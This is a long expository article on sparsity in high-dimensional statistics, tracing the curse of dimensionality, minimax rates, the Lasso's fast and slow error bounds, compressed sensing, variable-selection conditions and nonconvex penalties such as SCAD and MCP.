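# Sparsity and the curse of dimensionality: from the Lasso to compositional sparsity in deep networks

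## Why learning a function of many variables needs structure

Regression estimates an unknown function from noisy examples of its inputs and outputs. For example, a doctor might want to predict a patient's blood pressure from 128 other measurements, using the records of a few thousand earlier patients. Without further assumptions, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s.

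Statisticians get around the curse of dimensionality by assuming that the function has structure. One family of such assumptions is called sparsity. The older form, which is the basis of the Lasso, a method from the 1990s for fitting linear models, assumes that few of the input variables matter. A later form lets every variable matter but assumes that the function is a composition of many small functions with few inputs each. Several theories of deep neural networks use this assumption.

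### Regression and its yardsticks

Each of the n observations consists of a vector x of d input variables and one output y. The standard model is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the unknown function and ε is noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². An estimator is any rule that turns the n observations into an estimate f̂ of f. Its prediction error is the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² over new inputs x drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. This excludes the noise in the new outputs, which no rule could predict. The convergence rate is how fast the prediction error falls as n grows. Halving the error takes twice the data if it falls as 1/n and four times the data if it falls as n^(−1/2).

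No estimator is best for every function, because even one that ignores the data and always returns f = 0 cannot be beaten when the true function is 0. Statisticians therefore compare estimators by their largest error on any function in a chosen class. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any estimator can reduce this worst-case error as the sample grows. Establishing this rate requires proving that some estimator reaches it and that no estimator beats it. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, notes that judging by the worst case is pessimistic, since algorithms often do better. The results also depend heavily on the class, which must be small enough to give useful bounds but still contain the interesting problems.

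Without restrictions on the class of functions, no algorithm can guarantee good predictions from a finite sample. Bach proves this for classification with two labels by spreading the inputs over k points and tossing a coin for the label of each point. The n training labels then give no information about points outside the sample, and when k is much larger than n, almost every new input is such a point. So for every algorithm and every n, there are problems on which it does essentially no better than guessing, even though the labels contain no noise.

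### Linear functions

The simplest restriction is to linear functions, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, where θ is a vector of d unknown coefficients. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and outputs. Its mean squared error at the training inputs is exactly σ²d/n, and Bach's proof of this has a simple geometric interpretation. The n outputs form a vector in n-dimensional space, and the predictions that a linear model can produce fill a d-dimensional subspace. Least squares projects the outputs onto this subspace. The true values already lie in it, so the projection affects only the noise, keeping the part that lies in the subspace. The noise has an average squared length of σ² in each direction, so the part that remains has an average squared length of σ²d, or σ²d/n per observation.

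Predicting at new inputs is harder. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that least squares has the smallest possible worst-case error over all linear functions, and that this error is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). For Gaussian inputs it equals σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is close to σ²d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,000 observations and 100 variables, the error is 0.11σ² instead of 0.10σ², but it rises to 9.1σ² with 900 variables and 110σ² with 990.

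When d exceeds n, least squares has no unique solution, because some nonzero direction v in coefficient space satisfies v·x = 0 for every training input x. Adding a multiple of v to θ leaves every training prediction unchanged but can change predictions at new inputs by any amount. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, including the noise, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

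Estimating a linear model accurately when the number of variables d is large relative to the sample size n requires an assumption about the coefficient vector θ. If only s of the d coefficients are nonzero and we know which ones, least squares on those s variables has an error of about σ²s/n, where σ² is the noise variance, however large d is. The Lasso is designed to come close to this error without knowing which coefficients are nonzero. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, relies on θ being short rather than sparse. Bach's bound on its error depends on the noise level, n, and the lengths of θ and the input vectors, but not explicitly on d. However, the bound falls as n^(−1/2) instead of 1/n, and input vectors usually get longer as variables are added, which increases the bound.

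### Smooth functions

Many functions of interest are not linear. The classical weaker assumption is smoothness, which limits how abruptly f can change. A function with smoothness α = 1 changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs. With α = 2, its slopes obey the same limit. In general α is roughly the number of derivatives. (The formal version, Hölder smoothness, requires bounded partial derivatives up to the largest whole number below α. The highest of these may change by at most a constant times the distance raised to the leftover power.)

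Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that the minimax rate for functions of d variables with smoothness α is n^(−α/(2α+d)), which becomes n^(−2α/(2α+d)) for squared error. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found the optimal rate for the error at a single point, and the proof shows where the formula comes from.

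One can estimate f at x by using least squares to fit a low-degree polynomial to the observations within distance r of x. Because f behaves differently at points farther from x, the fit has a squared error of order r^(2α). Noise adds about σ²/(n·r^d), since the fit averages over about n·r^d observations. Increasing r raises the first error and lowers the second. They balance at r = n^(−1/(2α+d)), where both are of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

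No method can beat the rate n^(−α/(2α+d)). Suppose that f is either 0 or a single smooth bump of width n^(−1/(2α+d)) and height n^(−α/(2α+d)), which is about as tall as smoothness α permits at that width. Roughly n^(2α/(2α+d)) observations fall under the bump, and the squared signal in each is n^(−2α/(2α+d)). The product is 1 for every n, so the evidence for the bump does not grow with n, and any test between the two functions has an error probability that does not shrink. An estimate closer to the wrong function is off by at least half the bump's height.

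For α = 2 the exponent is 4/(4+d), so halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times the data.

| Input variables d | Prediction error falls as | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−4/7) | 3.4 times |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 128 | n^(−1/33) | 2^33, about 8.6 billion, times |

In high dimension, a point has no near neighbours to average. If inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that captures 1% of them has a side of 0.01 with one variable, 0.63 with 10 and 0.96 with 128. With 128 variables, the "neighbourhood" therefore covers nearly the whole range of every variable. Stone's recipe has the same problem. With n = 1 billion observations, α = 2 and d = 128, the ideal ball has a radius of about 0.85 and holds about n^(1/33) observations, which is fewer than two (ignoring constants).

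More smoothness helps only if it grows with d. To recover the n^(−4/5) rate with 128 variables, f would need smoothness 256. Local polynomials can exploit this smoothness, but plain weighted averages cannot. As Bach explains, nonnegative weights cannot cancel the curvature of f around x, so these averages gain nothing from smoothness beyond the second derivative.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, calls such rates "extremely slow" and judges the sample sizes of deep learning far too small to make up for them. Yet AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from 1.2 million images of about 50,000 pixels each. This is consistent with the minimax rate, which concerns the worst smooth function and large n, but it suggests that the functions people want to learn have structure beyond smoothness. Some of that structure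 may be in the inputs. Bach notes that when they lie on a surface of lower dimension, that dimension can replace d in the rate. Sparsity, by contrast, is an assumption about the structure of the function itself.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) network computes its output in layers. The first layer takes weighted sums of the d inputs, adds a constant (the shift) to each, and applies the function max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Each later hidden layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and a final weighted sum gives the output. The weights and shifts are the network's parameters, the depth is the number of hidden layers, and the width is the number of units (weighted sums) in a layer. A network with 128 inputs and two hidden layers of width 100 has 128×100 + 100×100 + 100 = 22,900 weights and 200 shifts. AlexNet has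 60 million parameters, or 50 per training image.

The usual way to set the weights is stochastic gradient descent. It starts from random weights and picks one observation, or a small batch, at random. It computes the gradient, the rate at which the squared error on that observation or batch changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this error. It then repeats the process with another random pick. Each step takes little computation because it uses one observation or a small batch rather than all n observations. For linear models, the squared error is convex (bowl-shaped), and with suitable step sizes the method provably approaches the minimum error. For networks, the squared error is not convex, and the method is guaranteed in general only to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be a minimum.

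### Three meanings of sparsity

Researchers use the word sparsity to describe the inputs, the network or the way the function is put together, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Sparsity in the inputs means only s of the d variables affect the output. In a linear model, the other d − s coefficients are zero, which is called linear sparsity. A nonlinear function can also depend on only a few of its inputs.

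Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are zero. It is a property of the network, not of the function the network is supposed to learn. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem is about such networks, with the number of nonzero parameters as the quantity to tune. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are sparse by construction because each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below.

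Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of constituent functions that each take at most a small constant number of inputs, here t, and the number of constituents grows no faster than a polynomial in d. For example, a knockout tournament finds the highest of 128 scores with 127 comparisons of two numbers each, so t = 2, even though the result depends on all 128 scores and s = 128. Conversely, a function that depends on only 10 of 128 variables but combines those 10 in an arbitrary way has s = 10 and can't be broken into constituents with fewer than 10 inputs, so t = 10.

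A network with sparse weights can approximate a compositionally sparse function well by giving each constituent function its own small subnetwork and setting the weights to zero between subnetworks that don't feed into each other. Inferring compositional sparsity from a network's weights is less safe, because a network with mostly zero weights can still be a poor match for the function behind the data, and a densely connected one can compute a sparse composition.

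### Approximation, estimation and computation

Any guarantee that a network will learn f must cover approximation, estimation and computation. Approximation requires that some network of manageable size come close to f. Estimation requires that the n noisy observations be enough to identify a good network among all those of that size. Computation requires that an algorithm find that network in a reasonable time.

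Enlarging the class of candidate functions reduces approximation error but tends to increase estimation error. Bach illustrates this with 20 noisy observations of a quadratic function, fitted by polynomials of degree 0 to 14. The training error falls with every added degree, but the error on new data falls at first and then rises, because higher-degree polynomials can also fit the noise.

Theorists often set computation aside by studying the empirical risk minimiser, the function in the class that fits the training data best, whether or not any algorithm can find it. Schmidt-Hieber's bound instead includes a term for the gap between the training error that a method achieves and the lowest possible one. He leaves open how large that gap is for stochastic gradient descent. Danhofer and colleagues, who argue that compositional sparsity explains the success of deep learning, grant that a function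 may have a compact network representation and still be infeasible to learn from examples.

The gap can appear even in a toy problem. Bach generated noiseless data with one input variable from a ReLU network with 3 hidden units, then trained other networks on it by stochastic gradient descent, with fresh data at every step. A network with 5 hidden units can reproduce the target exactly, yet none of 20 random starts brought the error close to zero. With 20 units most starts succeeded, and with 100 units all did. The failures were therefore computational, since the networks could represent the target and the supply of data was unlimited.

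## 1994–2011: The Lasso and the proof that sparsity gives a fast rate

If someone told us which s of the d variables matter, least squares on those variables would have an error of about σ²s/n. Between 1994 and 2011 statisticians proved that a method can come within a factor of order log d of this error without being told which variables matter, and that no method can do much better in general. The proof assumes a condition on the inputs, and a stricter condition is needed to find the right variables.

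### Soft thresholding

In 1994 the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone studied a sparse problem simpler than regression. There are d unknown numbers θ₁, …, θ_d, most of them zero, and we have one measurement of each, with noise of variance σ². Using the measurements themselves as estimates gives an expected total squared error of dσ². Soft thresholding moves each measurement towards zero by a fixed amount τ, or sets it to zero if it is within τ of zero. With τ = 1, a measurement of 3 becomes 2, −1.5 becomes −0.5, and 0.8 becomes 0.

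The threshold τ should be just large enough to remove measurements that are pure noise. The largest of d independent Gaussian errors is about σ√(2 log d), with natural logarithms here and below, so this is a sensible value for τ. When d = 10,000 and σ = 1, τ is 4.3. Suppose ten of the numbers are large and the rest are zero. The method shifts each of the ten by τ and leaves the noise in place, so each has an expected squared error of τ² + 1 = 19.4. Nearly all the others become exactly zero, so the total is about 194, compared with 10,000 for the raw measurements and 10 for someone who knew which ten to keep.

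Most of the gap between 10 and 194 comes from the term 2 log d, which arises because the positions of the nonzero numbers are unknown. This term grows slowly with d, so with a million numbers instead of 10,000, the total rises only to 286.

### The Lasso

Robert Tibshirani's Lasso (1996), short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", brings this idea to regression. (Geophysicists had used a similar method in the 1980s.) It picks the coefficient vector that minimises

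(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of θ, written ‖θ‖₁, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. We assume each variable has a mean square of 1 over the sample, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units of measurement.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the design is orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different variables averages to zero over the sample. The objective then splits into d separate problems, each of which minimises (zⱼ − θⱼ)² + λ|θⱼ| up to a constant, where zⱼ is the ordinary least squares coefficient. When zⱼ > 0, the slope of this expression for positive θⱼ is 2(θⱼ − zⱼ) + λ, so the minimum is at θⱼ = zⱼ − λ/2 if that value is positive. If zⱼ is below λ/2, the expression increases as θⱼ moves away from zero in either direction, so the minimum is at exactly zero. The case zⱼ < 0 is symmetric,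 so the Lasso soft-thresholds the least squares coefficients with threshold λ/2.

Ridge regression replaces λ|θⱼ| with λθⱼ², and its solution is zⱼ/(1 + λ). Because the squared penalty has zero slope at zero, every nonzero zⱼ gives a nonzero coefficient. With λ = 1, least squares coefficients of 3 and 0.4 become 2.5 and 0 under the Lasso and 1.5 and 0.2 under ridge regression.

Belloni and Chernozhukov (2011), in *High Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models*, describe the same effect geometrically. Among all coefficient vectors that fit the data at least to a given level, the Lasso picks one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With two coefficients, these vectors fill an ellipse, and the vectors with an ℓ1 norm below some limit fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. As the limit rises, the diamond grows until it touches the ellipse, often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding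 shape for ridge regression is a circle, which has no corners. If noise moves the ellipse far enough, the diamond touches it along a side and the Lasso keeps both variables.

Penalising the number of nonzero coefficients is a more direct way to get sparse solutions, but no known algorithm for this avoids a search through subsets of variables in general. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 variables out of 10,000. The Lasso objective is convex, so standard algorithms minimise it quickly. However, the Lasso also shrinks the large coefficients, which a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients would not do.

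### Compressed sensing

An orthogonal design needs at least as many observations as variables. When d exceeds n, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly even without noise, and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm isn't obviously the true one.

In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) began with an experiment on a standard test image for medical scanners. They kept only the image's Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the waves that add up to the image) at 512 points along each of 22 lines. The usual reconstruction sets the missing coefficients to zero and produces severe artefacts. They instead looked for the image that matched the samples and had the smallest total variation, which adds up the sizes of the jumps between neighbouring pixels and so works like an ℓ1 norm. This recovered the original image exactly.

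Their main theorem is about recovering a signal of d values, of which s are nonzero, from about n Fourier coefficients at randomly chosen frequencies. Minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers the signal exactly, with a failure probability of order d^(−M), if s is at most about n/(29.6(M + 1) log d). For d = 1,000 and M = 1, that means 409 measurements for each nonzero value. In simulations with signals of a few hundred to a few thousand values, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time with only eight measurements per nonzero value.

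The random choice of frequencies matters. Take a signal of length 10,000 with a spike of height 1 at every hundredth position and zeros elsewhere. Its Fourier coefficients are zero except at multiples of 100. Measurements at the other 9,900 frequencies would all be zero, so no method could use them to distinguish the signal from one that is zero everywhere.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, extended the result to measurements that are randomly weighted sums of all the signal's values. They also covered signals that are only approximately sparse, with sorted values that decay like a power law. For these signals, the error from n random measurements is of the same order as the error from knowing the whole signal and keeping only its n/log d largest values. Donoho obtained closely related results at about the same time in *Compressed Sensing*,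 which gave the field its name.

In principle, noiseless recovery does not need the logarithm. Candes and colleagues prove that when d is prime, any 2s frequencies determine a signal with s nonzero values. But recovering the signal this way requires a search over all possible supports (sets of positions where the signal could be nonzero), and tiny errors in the data could ruin the answer. A more robust approach requires that the measurements roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector, so that different sparse signals give distinguishable measurements.

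Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, explain how many Gaussian measurements this requires. For one support, the probability that the measurements distort lengths badly is exponentially small in n. But the difference between two s-sparse signals has up to 2s nonzero values, and the measurements must preserve lengths for all supports of that size at once. The logarithm of the number of supports is of order s log(d/s), so n must be at least a constant times s log(d/s) to keep the sum of the failure probabilities small. Candes and Tao showed in 2005 that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every s-sparse signal exactly if the lengths are preserved accurately enough, as van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) recount in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*.

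### Deriving the fast rate

Noise makes exact recovery impossible, so the question becomes how large the error is. In *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008) gave what became the standard answer. The derivation below follows the simplified version in *Constraints and Conditions* by Gauraha and Parui (2016).

Let θ be the true coefficient vector, θ̂ the Lasso estimate and Δ = θ̂ − θ the error in the coefficients. Let E = (1/n) Σᵢ (Δ·xᵢ)² be the mean squared error of the predictions at the training inputs. Let a be the sum of |Δⱼ| over the s relevant variables and b the same sum over the irrelevant ones.

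The starting point is that θ̂ minimises the Lasso objective, so its value there is no larger than at θ. Substituting yᵢ = θ·xᵢ + εᵢ on both sides and cancelling the noise term that they share gives the basic inequality

E + λ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ 2 Σⱼ wⱼΔⱼ + λ‖θ‖₁, where wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼεᵢ.

Here wⱼ measures how strongly variable j happens to correlate with the noise. The sum containing wⱼ is what the Lasso can gain by fitting noise, and the penalty has to outweigh it.

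The sum is at most 2 max|wⱼ| times (a + b). Each wⱼ is Gaussian with variance σ²/n, so it exceeds 2σ√(log d/n) in absolute value with probability at most 2/d². Summing over the d variables, we find that the probability that any wⱼ does so is at most 2/d. If λ = 8σ√(log d/n), the noise term is therefore at most (λ/2)(a + b) with probability at least 1 − 2/d. The logarithm enters the bound because λ has to exceed the largest of d noise terms, just as the threshold did in Donoho and Johnstone's problem.

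Next, compare the two ℓ1 norms. On the relevant variables, replacing θ with θ̂ can lower the norm by at most a. On the irrelevant variables θ is zero, so the replacement raises the norm by exactly b. Hence ‖θ‖₁ − ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ a − b, and the basic inequality becomes

E ≤ (λ/2)(a + b) + λ(a − b) = (λ/2)(3a − b).

Since E can't be negative, b ≤ 3a, which is called the cone condition. The total error on the irrelevant coefficients is at most three times the total error on the relevant ones, even if there are thousands of irrelevant variables and only ten relevant ones.

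So far nothing connects errors in the coefficients to errors in the predictions. When d > n, some nonzero changes to the coefficients leave every prediction the same, and a could be large while E is zero. The restricted eigenvalue condition of Bickel and colleagues rules this out, but only inside the cone. It requires a constant κ > 0 such that

E ≥ κ² × (the sum of Δⱼ² over the relevant variables)

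for every Δ with b ≤ 3a, whichever s variables are the relevant ones. A sum of s absolute values is at most √s times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a ≤ √(sE)/κ.

Putting this into E ≤ (3λ/2)a gives E ≤ (3λ/2)√(sE)/κ. Dividing by √E and squaring yields

E ≤ 9λ²s/(4κ²) = (144/κ²) × σ² s log d / n.

This is the fast rate. The number of variables enters only through log d and, possibly, through κ.

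The argument gives the error at the training inputs, whereas prediction is usually about new ones. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, an inequality that Raskutti and colleagues prove implies that, with high probability, the root mean squared error at new inputs is at most 2√E + 12√(log d/n)(a + b). Since a + b ≤ 4a ≤ 4√(sE)/κ, the second term is of the same order as √E or smaller whenever s log d is below n and κ isn't tiny, so the same rate holds at new inputs.

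Bickel and colleagues also prove a version in which the true function can be any function, not just a sparse one. The error is then close to that of the best sparse approximation, plus a term of order s log d/n. Belloni and Chernozhukov give an example using wages and years of schooling from the 2000 US census. Wages jump around the years in which people complete advanced degrees, and low-degree polynomials miss these jumps. A polynomial with five terms had an error of 0.121. The Lasso picked five terms from a larger collection of functions, including lines with a bend at a given year, and refitting them by least squares gave an error of 0.040.

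### What the constants do to the bound

With n = 1,000 observations, d = 10,000 variables, s = 10 relevant ones and noise variance 1, s log d/n is 0.092, about nine times the error of 0.01 that least squares would achieve if we knew the relevant variables. This comparison favors the Lasso, because 0.092 leaves out the constants in its rate, which are large.

The derivation above has a factor of 144/κ², which guarantees an error of at most 13.3/κ². Because each variable has a mean square of 1, κ is at most 1, and correlation between variables makes it smaller. The theorem of Bickel and colleagues has a factor that always exceeds 128/κ², which gives a bound above 11.8/κ². The guaranteed probability that their bound holds falls to zero as the factor approaches 128/κ², so a useful guarantee needs a larger factor. Belloni and Chernozhukov choose λ more carefully and get 3.4/κ² with 90% confidence,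 but their κ has to hold over a wider cone, with 21 in place of 3, so it may be smaller.

Suppose that the ten relevant coefficients all equal 1 and that the inputs are uncorrelated. Predicting zero for everyone then has an error of 10. Two of the three guarantees are worse than 10, and the third is better only if κ² is above about 0.34.

The Lasso may still do well on such data. If an orthogonal design were possible with these numbers, the soft thresholding calculation would apply with noise of variance 1/n on each coefficient. The error would then be 194/1,000, or about 0.19, and the constant in front of s log d/n would be roughly 2. Most of the factor of 144 comes from covering every design that satisfies the condition and from loose inequalities in the proof. The theorem is much more useful for judging how the error changes with n, s and d than for predicting its size in a given study.

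### When the restricted eigenvalue condition holds

The condition fails if two variables are identical over the sample and one of them is relevant. Raising one coefficient by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes no prediction and gives a = b = 1, which is inside the cone. Bickel and colleagues point out that near-duplicates arise naturally. If the variables are step functions of time with closely spaced jumps, neighbouring steps are almost identical, even though a sparse combination of steps is a reasonable model.

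Raskutti and colleagues show, however, that random Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with probability close to 1 once n exceeds a constant times s log d. The variables may be correlated, as long as no sparse combination of them has a population variance close to zero. This is a weaker requirement than the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, which requires every small group of variables to be nearly orthogonal, so many ordinary correlated designs violate it.

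Checking the condition on a particular dataset is harder. One easily computed check, which is sufficient but not necessary, is that every pair of variables has a correlation below 1/(7s) in absolute value. With s = 10, the limit is 0.014. But with 1,000 observations, even independent variables have sample correlations of around 0.03 by chance, so the check fails on data for which the condition itself may well hold.

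The proof also works under a slightly weaker assumption. It uses κ only to bound a in terms of E, so it is enough to assume a ≤ √(sE)/φ for some φ > 0 inside the cone, for the actual set of relevant variables. This is the compatibility condition, which van de Geer and Bühlmann call "just a condition to make the proof go through". They compare the conditions in the literature and find it the weakest, with the restricted eigenvalue condition slightly stronger and restricted isometry stronger still.

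### The slow rate

Without any condition on correlations, a weaker bound survives. Go back to the basic inequality and replace a + b with the larger quantity ‖θ̂‖₁ + ‖θ‖₁. Then

E ≤ (λ/2)(‖θ̂‖₁ + ‖θ‖₁) + λ(‖θ‖₁ − ‖θ̂‖₁) ≤ (3λ/2)‖θ‖₁ = 12σ‖θ‖₁√(log d/n).

The error bound now falls as n^(−1/2) instead of 1/n, and it depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the number of relevant variables. A vector with thousands of tiny coefficients can therefore have the same bound as one with ten large ones. Doubling all the coefficients doubles this bound, whereas the fast rate doesn't depend on their size.

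With ten coefficients equal to 1, the slow bound at n = 1,000 is 11.5, which is below the fast bound of 13.3/κ². At n = 100,000, the slow bound is 1.15 and the fast bound is 0.13/κ². The fast bound is smaller once n is large enough, but how large depends on κ, and strongly correlated variables can require a very large sample.

The slow rate also shows that the restricted eigenvalue condition is sufficient but not necessary for good predictions. Duplicate variables violate the condition but hardly affect prediction, because the predictions are the same whichever copy gets the weight.

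### No method can do much better

Raskutti and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can remove the logarithm. If the design keeps sparse vectors distinguishable, then for every estimator there is an s-sparse θ for which the expected error at the training inputs is at least a constant times σ² s log(d/s)/n, where the constant depends on the design. The bound holds no matter how much computation the estimator uses.

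The argument resembles the one with the single bump for smooth functions, but with many alternatives instead of two. It uses a large collection of s-sparse vectors, chosen so that the predictions of any two differ by about δ² in mean square. There are so many possible supports that the logarithm of the collection's size can be of order s log(d/s). An estimator with an error well below δ² could identify which member of the collection generated the data, but the n observations carry only about nδ²/σ² units of information about this. By Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, no method can reliably identify the member with much less information than the logarithm of the collection's size. So no estimator can achieve an error well below δ² as long as nδ²/σ² is small compared with s log(d/s), and solving for δ² gives the lower bound.

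The same paper shows that least squares over all vectors with at most s nonzero coefficients reaches this rate. For every design, with no eigenvalue condition, its error is at most 81σ² s log(d/s)/n with high probability. However, this method requires the infeasible search over subsets. The Lasso achieves nearly the same rate in a reasonable time, but its proof requires stronger assumptions about the inputs.

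The remaining difference is between log d and log(d/s), which are 9.2 and 6.9 in the running example. The two are of the same order unless s is nearly proportional to d. SLOPE, a successor of the Lasso, removes the difference.

The lower bound also depends on the condition on the design. If all d variables are copies of one another, the model effectively has a single coefficient, the sum of the θⱼ, and the best possible prediction error is of order 1/n with no logarithmic factor. It is also impossible to tell which variables are relevant.

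### Finding the right variables

People often use the Lasso to learn which variables matter, for example which genes are connected with a disease. The fast rate doesn't guarantee that the Lasso selects the right ones. It can include irrelevant variables or leave out relevant ones, and ruling out each kind of error requires its own assumption.

Correlation with relevant variables can cause the Lasso to select irrelevant ones. Gauraha and Parui use a design with five variables, each with variance 1. The first four are relevant and uncorrelated with one another. The fifth is irrelevant but has correlation ρ with each of the other four. Here we set ρ = 0.4 and the four relevant coefficients to 1, with no noise.

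The best linear prediction of the fifth variable from the others is 0.4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). If the fifth variable gets a small coefficient η, the Lasso can therefore lower each of the four relevant coefficients by 0.4η. This adds λη to the penalty and removes 1.6λη, so the penalty falls by 0.6λη. The substitution introduces a squared error proportional to η², which is negligible when η is small. So for any λ > 0, including the irrelevant fifth variable lowers the Lasso's objective.

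Solving the problem exactly for λ = 0.12 gives coefficients of 0.9 for the four relevant variables and 0.1 for the fifth. A larger sample permits a smaller λ, which shrinks the false coefficient in proportion but doesn't make it zero. The predictions are still accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.018. In this design κ² is at least 0.2, so the fast rate applies.

The irrepresentable condition, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu introduced in 2006, excludes such cases. It considers the coefficients from regressing each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones. When each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding θⱼ, their sum must be less than 1 in absolute value. Here the sum is 4ρ, so the condition holds for ρ below 1/4 and fails above it, although the correlations are possible and the restricted eigenvalue condition holds for ρ up to 1/2. If two of the four relevant coefficients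 were −1 instead of 1, the sum would be zero and the Lasso would leave out the fifth variable.

Van de Geer and Bühlmann show that the condition is sufficient and essentially necessary for the Lasso to exclude every irrelevant variable. They use a slightly stronger form that must hold for every combination of signs, because the true signs are unknown. A uniform version of it, with the sums bounded away from 1, implies the compatibility condition. The reverse isn't true, as the example with five variables shows. The condition is hard to meet in practice, because with many relevant variables, modest correlations are enough to push one of the sums past 1. It also depends on which variables are relevant, which is what we want to find out.

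Leaving out relevant variables is a separate problem that occurs even on an orthogonal design. In the running example, a threshold of σ√(2 log d/n), or 0.136, removes nearly all the pure noise. The estimate for a relevant variable with a coefficient of 0.1 falls below that threshold about 87% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would still miss this variable half the time and would select about 16 irrelevant ones. Reliable selection thus requires every nonzero coefficient to be larger than a constant times σ√(log d/n). The general theorems for correlated designs require much larger coefficients. One that Gauraha and Parui cite requires at least 4λs/φ², where φ is the compatibility constant. With the λ from the derivation above, that is 31 or more in the running example.

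Accurate prediction does not require a minimum signal size, because missing a weak variable adds little error. On an orthogonal design, dropping a coefficient of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

Discarding the small coefficients after running the Lasso partly remedies false inclusions. Belloni and Chernozhukov show that this recovers the exact set of relevant variables if every relevant coefficient is more than twice as large as the largest error in any estimated coefficient. In the five-variable design, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the four coefficients of 0.9 and drops the one of 0.1. This method does not require the irrepresentable condition, but it relies even more heavily on the assumption that no relevant coefficient is small.

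## 2001–2026: Successors of the Lasso and the limits of efficient algorithms

Even with the fast rate, the Lasso has several weaknesses. It shrinks large coefficients, its penalty depends on an unknown noise level, its error contains log d where log(d/s) is achievable, and it provides no confidence intervals. Statisticians have fixed each of these with a modified method that still runs quickly. Designs with strongly correlated variables are a harder problem. Searching over all subsets of variables predicts well on them, but no known efficient algorithm does so in general, and some evidence suggests that part of this gap is unavoidable.

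### Shrinkage

On an orthogonal design, the Lasso shrinks every large coefficient by the threshold τ = λ/2. This shrinkage caused nearly all of the error of 194 in the earlier example with 10,000 numbers. It does not diminish as coefficients grow, because the penalty keeps rising with slope λ.

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, proposed SCAD, a penalty that levels off as coefficients grow in magnitude. Its slope is λ for magnitudes up to τ, falls linearly to zero between τ and γτ for some γ > 2, and stays at zero beyond that. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, proposed the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which starts to level off as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero. Its slope is λ(1 − |θⱼ|/(γτ)) up to γτ and zero beyond that.

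Zou's adaptive Lasso, introduced in *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties* (2006), gives each coefficient its own weight in the ℓ1 penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|/|θ⁰ⱼ|, where θ⁰ is a preliminary estimate, so coefficients that are large in θ⁰ get a lighter penalty. The objective stays convex, but the method depends on a good preliminary estimate, which least squares can't provide when d exceeds n.

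The table compares the methods on an orthogonal design with the threshold set to 1. The last column shows hard thresholding, the effect of penalising the number of nonzero coefficients.

| Least squares coefficient | Lasso | Adaptive Lasso | SCAD (γ = 3.7) | MCP (γ = 3) | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.59 | 3 | 3 |
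| 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the example with 10,000 numbers, MCP with γ = 3 would reduce the total error from 194 to about 10 if the ten large numbers are well above 12.9 (three times the threshold).

Zhang proves that MCP finds exactly the right variables with high probability if every relevant coefficient exceeds a constant times σ√(log d/n) and no small group of variables is close to collinear. The theorem holds without the irrepresentable condition. Zhang also simulated datasets with 300 observations, 200 variables and relevant coefficients half as large as the noise's standard deviation. With 40 relevant variables and the standard penalty level, MCP selected exactly those 40 in 81% of the datasets, SCAD in 27% and the Lasso in none. With ten relevant variables, the figures were 77%, 71% and 45%.

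The SCAD and MCP penalties are nonconvex, so their objectives can have many local minima. Zhang's algorithm follows a path of solutions starting from zero, and his theorem applies to the solution it reaches. Another approach is to replace the concave penalty with its tangent at an initial estimate, which turns the problem into a weighted Lasso. According to *Strong oracle optimality of folded concave penalized estimation* (2012), one such step gives the same answer as least squares on the relevant variables if the initial estimate is good enough.

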